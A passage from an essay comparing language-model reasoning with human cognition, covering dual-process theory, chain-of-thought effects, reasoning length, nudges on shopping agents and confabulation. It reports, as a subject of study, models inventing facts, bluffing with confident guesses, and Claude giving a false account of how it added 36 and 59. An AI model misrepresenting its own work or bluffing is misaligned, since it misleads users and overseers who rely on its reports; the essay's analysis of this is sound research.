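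The conclusion that GPT-3 had only a fast system came mostly from its architecture rather than its errors. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that a person might give the tempting answer after careful but mistaken reasoning. They rule this out for models, arguing that models lack the internal machinery for System 2 thinking. In an earlier draft, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) identify part of what is missing as a short-term memory for re-examining assumptions and testing alternatives. They add that the text a model has written can serve as such a memory, much as a notepad does for people. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, quotes Kosinski as saying that the models "do not have internal reasoning loops". That is true of a forward pass, but a model forms a loop outside the pass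 when it writes a token and reads it back.

GPT-3's human-like mistakes were also less typical of language models than they might seem. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, published in 2024, found that most wrong answers by the models it tested did not match the usual human error. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like biased answers, at only 21.7%. However, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that more advanced or larger models responded more like people in experiments on economic preferences.

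### Long proofs

A system that cannot correct itself should do badly on long tasks where one mistake can ruin the result, such as writing a mathematical proof. Fortune (July 2026) reported mathematician Kevin Buzzard's view that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another result from the release, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which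 also has a Lean version. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

LeCun's formula shows why such results are hard to explain without some form of correction. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result in the October release took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. Suppose a run takes 1 million tokens, and only one token in 100,000 introduces an error the model cannot recover from. The chance of success is then about $e^{-10}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant), or 0.0045%. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the expected number of successes would be about 0.2. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or more than 230. Fatal errors may be rarer than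 this, but it is much more likely that most errors are not fatal. A model can try an approach, find that it fails and abandon it, so the wrong tokens do no lasting harm.

It seems unlikely that something outside the model did all the checking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Only 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates at release, so the model could evidently find a proof before a full certificate existed. For ten earlier results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model formalised the arguments in Lean after finding them.

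The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about the model's own checking, because Lean may have rejected faulty steps along the way. The 199-page proof also came from a different procedure than the rest of OpenAI's release, probably one that used far more computation. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten problems, so outsiders cannot follow most of its false starts and corrections.

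The checking inside these systems is also fallible. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. By 20 November, according to Aaronson, several AI results without Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, but none with certificates had. Lean catches mistakes that the models miss. Still, the proofs are strong evidence that a model writing at length can abandon a first attempt and replace it with something better, which is at least part of a reflective system's job.

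### What is left of the argument

A weaker version of the argument holds. A single pass has limited depth, so a model that has to answer at once cannot carry out an arbitrarily long chain of dependent steps. This limit matters when a user asks for a one-word answer or a developer turns off written reasoning to save money. Later layers can offset what earlier ones have added, so some correction is possible within a pass, but only within the same depth.

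The architecture also doesn't guarantee that a model will start checking when it should. Training can make written reasoning a habit. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out steps for 97% of the reflection problems without being told to. But a habit can fail to start, and a model can use the extra text to defend its first answer instead of checking it. On some tasks, written steps even make answers worse. People often fail to start checking too, so this failure doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

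Depth and triggering call for different tests. If a model fails to track cups when it must answer immediately but succeeds when it can write down each arrangement, the problem is probably depth. GPT-3's mistakes on questions with false assumptions look more like failures of triggering. Asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, a model may answer "Antoni Gaudí" even though it knows that the church is in Barcelona. Hagendorff and colleagues used separate questions to check whether the model had the relevant knowledge, and counted an answer as intuitive only if it did. When they told GPT-3 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, its share of correct answers rose from 18% to 54%. But that instruction also hinted that something might be wrong with the question, which a reflective system would need to suspect without a hint.

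## Whether written step-by-step reasoning behaves like human deliberation

A chain of thought can let a model carry out more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows, but writing out intermediate steps does this for any procedure, whether or not it resembles human thought. If written reasoning behaves like human deliberation, it should resemble it in other ways too. Thinking in words makes people worse at certain tasks, so a chain of thought should make models worse at them, at least where the cause also applies to models. Models should write more on problems that take people longer. They should also start reasoning when a problem calls for it and stop when further work is unlikely to help, as people do to some extent.

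### Tasks that people do worse when they think

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six kinds of task on which verbal thinking makes people perform worse, and adapted a well-known experiment of each kind for models. They expected models to show the same harm on three of them, where it seems to come from the limits of language or a preference for general rules, which models trained on text probably share. In the other three, the harm depends on a difference between people and models, such as people's small working memory.

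The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ranges cover different versions of a task.

| Task | Why thinking in words hurts people | Harm expected in models? | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string fits a hidden letter pattern | The pattern is hard to put into words | Yes | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognise a face | Words capture faces poorly | Yes | 64.0% | 51.2% |
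| Learn labels that break a rule | Explaining favours simple rules | Yes | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot a contradiction | People untrained in logic explain it away | No | 51–53% | 74–94% |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | Words displace imagined movement | No | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four flats | The details overload working memory | No | 47–80% | 45–87% |

In the letter task, an artificial grammar determines which letters may follow which. The model sees 15 strings that obey the grammar and has to decide whether a new one does too, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Of the eight models that could answer either with or without a chain of thought, seven did worse with one, though for some the drop was only about two percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a subset of 440 problems, while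 GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same subset answering directly. This 36.3-point gap is between two different models, because the researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning. But GPT-4o's own score fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it used a chain of thought, so reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap.

In the face task, the model had to find the same person among five images that all matched one verbal description. All six models that could take several images did worse with a chain of thought, though the drop was not significant for one of them. Two scored below chance even without a chain of thought, so their results provide little evidence.

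The vehicle task is the clearest example of step-by-step reasoning hurting performance. Models labelled the same ten vehicles repeatedly, with feedback, until they got all ten right in one round or had completed 15 rounds. One feature predicted the label for eight of the vehicles, but each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could get every label right by remembering which label went with which plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got every label right by the second or third round. With chain of thought, it needed 331% more rounds on average and often stayed at eight correct, even though the right labels for the other two were already in its context. Chain of thought also more than doubled the number of rounds that two Claude models needed.

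The remaining three tasks gave mixed results. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-4o's detection of contradictions, but it reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on most of the test sets. Reasoning made no significant difference to any model on the cups task. It mostly helped in the choice of flats, though Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

### How far the comparison predicted these results

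Liu and colleagues stated specific expectations that could have proved wrong. They also gave reasons why three of the effects should not carry over to models, which a loose analogy between models and people would not have provided. But they published the expectations in the same paper as the results, so readers have to trust that the reasons came first.

The paper does check whether using psychology to choose tasks worked better than chance for finding cases where reasoning hurts performance. The researchers drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons, the number in their own experiments, from an earlier collection of 378 comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought. No sample had a larger average loss from reasoning than their experiments did, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which reasoning hurt performance. The test treats the 50 comparisons as independent,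 though they come from just six tasks. The result is therefore probably less certain than these figures suggest, but psychology was evidently still useful for finding failures.

It is less certain that the models fail for the same reasons people do. Any system that turns a face into a short description will lose detail, so the face result may follow from the task alone. The vehicle result is closer to the human case, because people who explain their answers also focus on the broad rule. A strong instruction to match licence plates restored chain-of-thought performance to the level of direct answers, so the harm came from what the model looked for without that instruction rather than from writing steps as such.

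The models in these experiments date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the six tasks on 2026 models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the argument to tests of implicit bias. It proposes that these tests depend on the same kind of statistical learning as artificial grammars, so if reasoning disrupts one, it might disrupt the other. In some settings, reasoning cut the models' bias by up to 91%. Standard dual-process theory also predicts that deliberation reduces bias, so this result supports the wider comparison with human deliberation more than it supports Liu and colleagues' particular explanation.

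Other recent results fit the comparison with human deliberation less well. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on character-level tasks such as checking palindromes. With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 with reasoning turned off and 0.886 with it on. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's score. People presumably check palindromes better when they work carefully, so if reasoning worked like deliberation, Qwen should have scored higher with it on. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking made models better at working out what a speaker meant but worse at some questions about physics and the scope of words, where they sometimes abandoned a correct first answer.

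### Solving times and the length of reasoning

In a 2025 PNAS study, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared effort instead of accuracy. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles with coloured grids. They timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends largely on the hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

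Language models generated more tokens on problems that took people longer. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that token counts for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correlated with human times at 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 across types. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times. The 0.97 figure is based on only seven points.

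Three letters criticised the study. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that the researchers had assumed a causal link. When they varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about questions as easy as 2 + 2. Another letter questioned whether written steps reflect the computation behind an answer, and a third pointed out that similar behaviour does not establish a shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were defending a regularity in how much effort problems receive, and left open which algorithm produces it.

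Some correlation would appear even if models and people had nothing in common except working in steps, because adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two. Hu and Wang's arithmetic results slightly weaken this objection. Two GPT-OSS models wrote more on the harder version of a sum in 47 of 48 comparisons, which the number of steps might explain. But people also slow down when a sum in digits involves carrying, and show no reliable slowdown when the numbers are spelled out as words. The larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. The number of steps is the same in both formats, so it cannot explain the difference.

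Hu and Wang also found that the correlations stayed the same at low, medium and high effort, and concluded that how a model distributes its reasoning is fixed during training. This is weak evidence because the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on several tasks, and they warn that a stable correlation would mean little in that case. They cite better evidence from earlier work on distillation, where developers train a model to imitate another model's written reasoning. The imitating models still reasoned at length, but their average correlation with the time people took fell from 0.64 to 0.34, so a model that reasons at length doesn't necessarily reason longer on problems people find harder.

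Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule out formal structure as the reason that models' reasoning length tracks human effort. The study used problems that require finding the best explanation of some facts, because their difficulty can't be judged from their form. Reasoning length still tracked human effort in three models, and models and people tended to make similar errors.

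### Knowing when to stop

Two systems can agree on which problems are hard but respond differently to the difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates these by reanalysing the PNAS data together with the human datasets behind it. The analysis compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem using the regression

$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \beta_M c_i M_i + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon_i.$$

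Here $t_i$ is the time or number of tokens spent on attempt $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and $M_i$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The $\delta$ and $\gamma$ terms allow for differences between agents and between problems, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The key coefficient, $\beta_M$, measures how the link between length and correctness differs between models and people.

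On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models tended to write more when they failed. Relative to the human pattern, the models' failures were nearly twice as long ($\beta_M$ = −0.66). The result was similar but weaker on intuitive reasoning problems. On relational reasoning problems, whether models wrote more when they failed or when they succeeded depended on the analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang could compare different models on a puzzle but not the same model's successful and failed attempts at it.

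People seem to fail quickly because some give up. Among failed attempts at the grid puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some participants worked hard and still failed. Giving up can be sensible when time is scarce. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where more thinking was more useful, especially if they were strong players. A model doesn't get tired or bored, and nothing discourages it from using more tokens unless training or a limit does.

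Models also reason at length when there is little to gain, which researchers call overthinking. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes outputs on trivial problems that are tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, with hardly any improvement. As the reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises and then falls. One cause is that models fail to recognise when they have reached a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies the harmful cases by tracking whether the answer is correct at successive points in the reasoning, including after the first correct answer.

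A long chain of thought isn't necessarily thorough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. The models abandoned approaches too early, which is sometimes called underthinking, and the abandoned attempts added up to a long text. Extra thinking can also do harm on hard questions, not only easy ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what people in a story know or believe. Extra effort made no significant difference on two simpler sets of questions, and slow thinking did harm only when the task was complex.

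These findings are evidence against using the length of reasoning to measure deliberation, but they do not show that the extra reasoning is useless in general. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a task that separates gathering evidence from combining it into a decision, and found that extended reasoning greatly improved how well models combined it.

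### Training a fast or slow style

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to produce the two kinds of thinking through training. They wrote 2,000 questions based on ten well-known mental shortcuts, mostly using GPT-4o, and gave each question a quick, intuitive answer and a careful, analytical one. An expert reviewed and modified about a fifth of the answers. To keep the models from learning to prefer longer answers, the researchers adjusted the answers until each kind averaged 82 to 84 tokens. They then trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one kind or the other.

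The versions trained on careful answers did better on arithmetic and on symbolic tasks such as joining the last letters of words. The versions trained on intuitive answers did better on commonsense questions and gave shorter answers. The two sets of training answers were about equally long, so the difference in output length can't have come from copying their length. In seven more versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds, accuracy changed steadily as the share of careful answers rose.

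The intuitive models gave more definite answers and the careful ones expressed more uncertainty, but this result is harder to interpret because overconfidence was one of the ten shortcuts in the training data. In one example, the question is whether someone will do well in an interview. The intuitive response says yes and lists the person's strengths, while the careful one recommends preparation. A model trained on such pairs could learn to sound sure without any change in how it assesses its answers.

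The labels also overstate what the experiment tested, because Ziabari and colleagues trained models on correlates of the two types, such as bias, and not on the use of working memory. But they showed that a preference learned from everyday questions can carry over to arithmetic, which suggests that training can strengthen or weaken a model's general tendency to work through problems. In Stanovich's terms, this tendency resembles the disposition to reflect more than the capacity for it.

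### Nudges on shopping agents

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. A preselected default is supposed to work on automatic thinking, because accepting it takes no effort, while information about other people's choices works only if someone considers it. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* to predict that reasoning should weaken the effect of defaults and strengthen the effect of information about others' choices.

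Researchers tested 3,600 agents running on six models in a simulated online grocery, where each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. Some agents saw one product already selected, others saw one marked as having the highest customer satisfaction, and a control group saw neither. The researchers either turned reasoning off or set it to high. They varied which product the nudge favoured, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the favoured product half the time.

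| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected default | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions held on average. Reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the default and raised the odds of following the social cue by about 70%. But the two effects appeared mainly in different models. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time instead of 84%, while GPT-5.4-mini followed the social cue 99% of the time instead of 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 did not follow the cue more often with reasoning, and some models already followed it 100% of the time without reasoning. The averages therefore fit the idea of two modes of thought better than the results for most individual models do.

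An explanation without psychology would make much the same predictions. An agent that uses relevant information more carefully should rely more on satisfaction ratings, which are evidence about a product, and less on preselection, which is not. The human evidence is also weaker than the theory suggests. In the original experiment with shoppers, how much people enjoyed effortful thinking made only a slight and inconsistent difference to their responses.

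Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, used suggestions that carried no information. In their game, players pay to uncover prize values before choosing a basket, and the game may suggest a basket at random. People accepted 35% of suggestions made before their first choice. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 64% with minimal reasoning and 60% with low reasoning, and acceptance fell further as effort rose. This supports the idea that reasoning helps models judge what a cue is worth, and counts against a general rule that reasoning strengthens every cue that needs some thought. But the first idea doesn't explain all the results. At medium effort, the three reasoning models the researchers compared accepted defaults less often than people did, even though accepting them was beneficial on average.

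### Starting to think, and what does the thinking

In all these experiments, someone other than the model decided how much reasoning to allow. Companies sell reasoning the same way. *Exstill* (2026) describes effort settings that run from none to maximum for OpenAI's reasoning models, a similar setting for Google's Gemini, and open models that often default to the highest setting. GPT-5 has a router that sends each request to a fast or slower model depending on its complexity. The router has to estimate how hard a question is before any model has solved it, which is similar to the problem De Neys raised about what triggers slow thinking in people. Within the chosen setting, models still write more for some problems than others, so the product and the network both control the amount of reasoning.

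Another large difference is that a person's working memory is small, while a model can look back at everything in its context. In Liu and colleagues' version of the flats task, models had more than six times as many statements to weigh as the human participants, who had seen each one for four seconds. The models could treat the choice as a long sum. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent with restricted memory might do worse after reasoning, as people did. An experiment with such an agent would test the comparison better than the original task, because it would recreate the supposed cause of the human failure.

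The same model usually produces both the quick answer and the long reasoning. Some researchers take this as a sign that models lack the separate kinds of knowledge that fast and slow thinking draw on in people. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, built networks of words from free associations, dictionary definitions and categories. The three networks had distinct structures for people but not for two small language models. But the "human" definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database, while the associations came from thousands of volunteers, so the distinct structures may partly reflect the difference between a database and people's spontaneous answers.

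A language model's single network is less of a problem for the comparison with human deliberation if slow thinking is fast thinking with working memory added. On that view, the written text serves as the memory, and the same kind of forward pass produces every step. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models that skipped the long reasoning and answered straight away, but had several tries. On MiniF2F, a set of formal proof problems, the models solved 36.4% this way when a verifier checked their attempts, compared with 34.8% for a single attempt with full reasoning. Together, the short attempts used about a quarter as many tokens. Part of what long reasoning provides may therefore be repeated attempts, but in this test the verifier, rather than the model, picked out the successful one.

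## Confabulation in patients and in language models

Some people with brain damage accept wrong answers from their memory with full confidence, seemingly because they have lost an internal check on what they recall. Neurologists call this confabulation, and writers who apply the word to language models usually have these patients in mind. Psychologists also use it for the false explanations that people sincerely give for their own actions. In language models, the false memories correspond to invented facts, such as a reference to a paper nobody wrote, and the false explanations correspond to invented accounts of how the model reached its answer.

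### False memories after brain damage

*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who correctly reported that he was married and had four children. When asked how long he had been married, he said four months, but he had been married for 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted, which was also false. The first false answer is a primary confabulation, and the one he gave to defend it is a secondary confabulation.

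Most confabulations are plausible, which makes them hard to spot. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reports that bizarre or implausible confabulations accounted for less than 5% of the total in the group's studies. Patients usually mistake a habit or a repeated event for one particular event. One patient, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had only come to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed he needed a scan too. The friend did not exist, but the story did not make the radiologist suspicious.

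Gaps in memory are not enough to produce confabulation, although people often describe it as filling them. Patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have enormous gaps, yet McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, know of no equivalent of confabulation among them. Dalla Barba and La Corte also reject the gap-filling account because confabulating patients tend to answer "I don't know" to questions nobody could be expected to answer. One exception, described in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, was a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder common in severe alcoholism, who had a raised confabulation score on such questions about his own past.

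Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues proposed a strategic-retrieval account, which attributes confabulation to faults in how people search for memories and check them. A question starts a search, and memory returns a candidate by association. A quick feeling of rightness then marks the candidate as acceptable or doubtful, and slower checks compare doubtful ones with what else the person knows. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, disturbs this process, so that a wrong memory feels right and the slower checks never start. This account closely resembles the default-interventionist model, in which people rarely rethink an answer that feels right.

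If that is the problem, some patients may still have the slower checks but not use them. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial, supports this. After treatment, patients confabulated less and expressed low certainty in their few remaining confabulations. The researchers argue that three weeks would have been too short to restore processes that the injury had destroyed.

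Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, places the fault earlier. He studies patients who act on their false beliefs, such as a retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her own therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. In his test, people watch a long series of pictures and respond whenever one repeats. They then see the same pictures again and must respond only to repeats within the new run. Every picture now looks familiar, so they have to judge whether they remember it from the current run. Healthy people find this easy, and other patients with amnesia do as well as before, but confabulating patients increasingly respond to pictures that have not yet appeared in the run.

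In healthy people, the brain's response to those pictures differs within 200 to 300 milliseconds, while recognition takes 400 to 600. Schnider concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, filters out memories irrelevant to the present before people consciously recognise them. A filter this early would not be a reflective system, because it acts before there is a first answer to reconsider.

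The anatomy is disputed. Schnider reports that every patient of this kind with a limited lesion had damage to the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex or to a region directly connected to it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 lesion sites, but they include patients who confabulate only when questioned. The fault may also extend beyond memory. The Psychologist describes a patient, M.L., who added features when copying a simple line drawing and gave the origins of words when asked for their definitions.

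### Hallucination, confabulation or guess

The usual word for a model's invented facts is "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a perception without an external cause, and that a language model has no perceptions. They prefer "confabulation", which they think avoids any suggestion of consciousness.

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about language models but keep "hallucination" for speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text, sometimes inserts words during silence or noise, much as people who hear voices are more likely to hear words in ambiguous sounds. For chatbots, they compare what makes errors likely. An eyewitness may "remember" broken glass after being asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other,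 and a model may defend a false premise contained in a question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people and models may both answer "two", although it was Noah who built the Ark. De Boer and colleagues do not count an error as confabulation if the model learned it from its training data, since the model is then simply misinformed.

The case against "hallucination" is convincing, but the case for "confabulation" is weaker. Confabulation requires that the speaker not intend to deceive and not realise that the statement is false. Any system without intentions or awareness, such as a stopped clock, automatically meets both conditions. We therefore learn little about models from the word unless we also carry over a claim from patients about what causes the errors.

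Smith and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that a model's output is probabilistic, but a model that always outputs its most probable token can also invent facts if that token is wrong. For the second, they compare models to a left hemisphere that has lost the moderating influence of the right, and human supervisors to the missing right hemisphere. Right-hemisphere damage often does leave patients unaware of their deficits. But the strategic-retrieval and reality-filtering accounts concern the frontal lobes' role in checking memories, and neither depends on a contrast between left and right.

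Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* also objects to "hallucination", but describes the errors as guesses. It compares a model to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin and writes an essay that credits Thomas Edison and cites a historian called John Smith. Most students would be too embarrassed to do this, but training encourages a model to guess and gives it no reason to be ashamed. On this view, the model gives its best answer while knowing that it is probably wrong.

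A guess of this kind differs from a confabulation because the person knows they are guessing. Henry believed what he said, while the student would know the essay was a bluff. As evidence that models bluff, Astral Codex Ten cites the finding that features related to deception are active while models make things up. A reader replied that people's brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when they endorse both equally. A model's internal activity could therefore differ between true and invented answers even if the model were confabulating. To show that a model is bluffing, researchers would need evidence that it represents its answer as doubtful and that this doubt affects what it does.

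*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant on one run and a different one on the next. This definition separates such errors from misconceptions learned in training, faulty reasoning and lies told for a reward. It is useful because anyone can test for confabulation by asking the question again. But it has little in common with the clinical meaning, since patients' confabulations tend to come from their own habits and are far from arbitrary.

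### What a missing monitor would predict

The clinical comparison becomes testable when it includes the claim that confabulation involves a failure of checking. De Boer and colleagues describe an "editor" in human memory that compares each retrieved item with earlier memories and the task at hand, and they see a similar weakness in checking in models. They limit the comparison to behaviour because they think the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally. They also waver on how much monitoring models lack, writing that models have no built-in monitoring of their own thinking but also that GPT-4 and GPT-5 show a rudimentary form of it.

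A model that lacks a monitor should behave differently from one that has a monitor but doesn't use it. If a model has no way to check its answers, telling it to check should not help much, and improvement would have to come from outside, for example from a search tool or a second model. If it can check but doesn't, as the treatment trial suggests of some patients, a prompt or further training should reduce invented facts without teaching the model any new facts. Some researchers have found internal signals that distinguish what a model knows from what it doesn't, which favours the idea of an unused monitor. Evidence from long proofs, where models abandon attempts that fail, also favours this idea, and it is too strong to say that reasoning models, at least, lack a monitor.

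Patients with hippocampal damage know less about their own past than most confabulating patients do, but they don't invent it. If models are similar, how often they invent facts should depend on more than how many facts they store. Two models that store the same facts could differ greatly in how often they answer "I don't know." This is plausible for a base model and the chatbot built from it, since Du found that the two store facts in the same places.

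The comparison is wrong about how the problem arises. A patient has lost a working monitor, whereas a base model never had one that its developers designed or trained for the purpose. Whatever checking a chatbot does is at least partly a product of later training. It would therefore be a mistake to look for the damaged part of a model. The incentives in training also give reason to expect many of the same behaviors, without any appeal to psychology. The clinical evidence adds the distinction between lacking an answer and failing to reject a bad one. Researchers who consider only the first would try to fix the problem by adding knowledge.

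### Explanations for actions with a hidden cause

The other kind of confabulation occurs without memory loss. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, what a patient sees on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot speak.

Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known experiment in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). A split-brain patient's left hemisphere saw a bird's foot, and his right hemisphere saw a snowstorm. His right hand then pointed to a matching picture of a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. When Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux asked why, only the left hemisphere could answer, and it had not seen the snow. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that the patient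 called the question simple and explained that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

Gazzaniga calls the process behind such answers the interpreter, and thinks it looks for order even where there is none. In another experiment, a light appeared at random at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20%. People who always guess "top" are right 80% of the time. Most people try to work out a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, as expected from guessing "top" 80% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere kept choosing "top", while the left looked for a pattern and, when asked, always had a theory about it.

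The left hemisphere also produced more false memories than the right, so the two kinds of confabulation may not be entirely separate in people. This gives some support to Smith and colleagues' account of the left hemisphere. But the hemispheres are less completely separated than the classic experiments suggest. *Visual integration across fixation* cites evidence that split-brain patients can detect objects anywhere in view and say where they are.

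Healthy people also give sincere but mistaken reasons. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its knit, sheerness or elasticity. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* notes that they denied that position had influenced them. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how participants could be led to give reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected. Some may have noticed the swap, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025)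 presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that participants can detect a swap without reporting it.

These experiments do not show that people are generally wrong about their reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes. The researchers then asked how much each attribute had mattered and compared the answers with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Models should therefore be compared with people whose self-knowledge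 is uneven and who confabulate when the real cause is hidden or unexpected.

### The schoolbook account of 36 + 59

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is the clearest case of a model inventing an explanation, because researchers can compare the account with the computation. Claude described carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying step in the forward pass, which combined a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit.

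The explanation fits the definition of confabulation fairly well, because it is false and there is no evidence that the model represented the real method and hid it. But the split-brain patient is the wrong comparison. Surgery had cut off his speaking hemisphere from the cause of the action, while nothing in a transformer separates the passes that write an explanation from the pass that did the sum. Later passes can read the activations from the earlier position, but experiments are needed to determine whether those activations contain a usable record of the method and whether the model has learned to use it.

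Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers are a closer match. They thought they had chosen their stockings for quality because that is how people usually choose stockings. Claude, explaining how it did a sum, described the method people usually describe. Both explanations came from general knowledge, and an outsider would have given the same ones.

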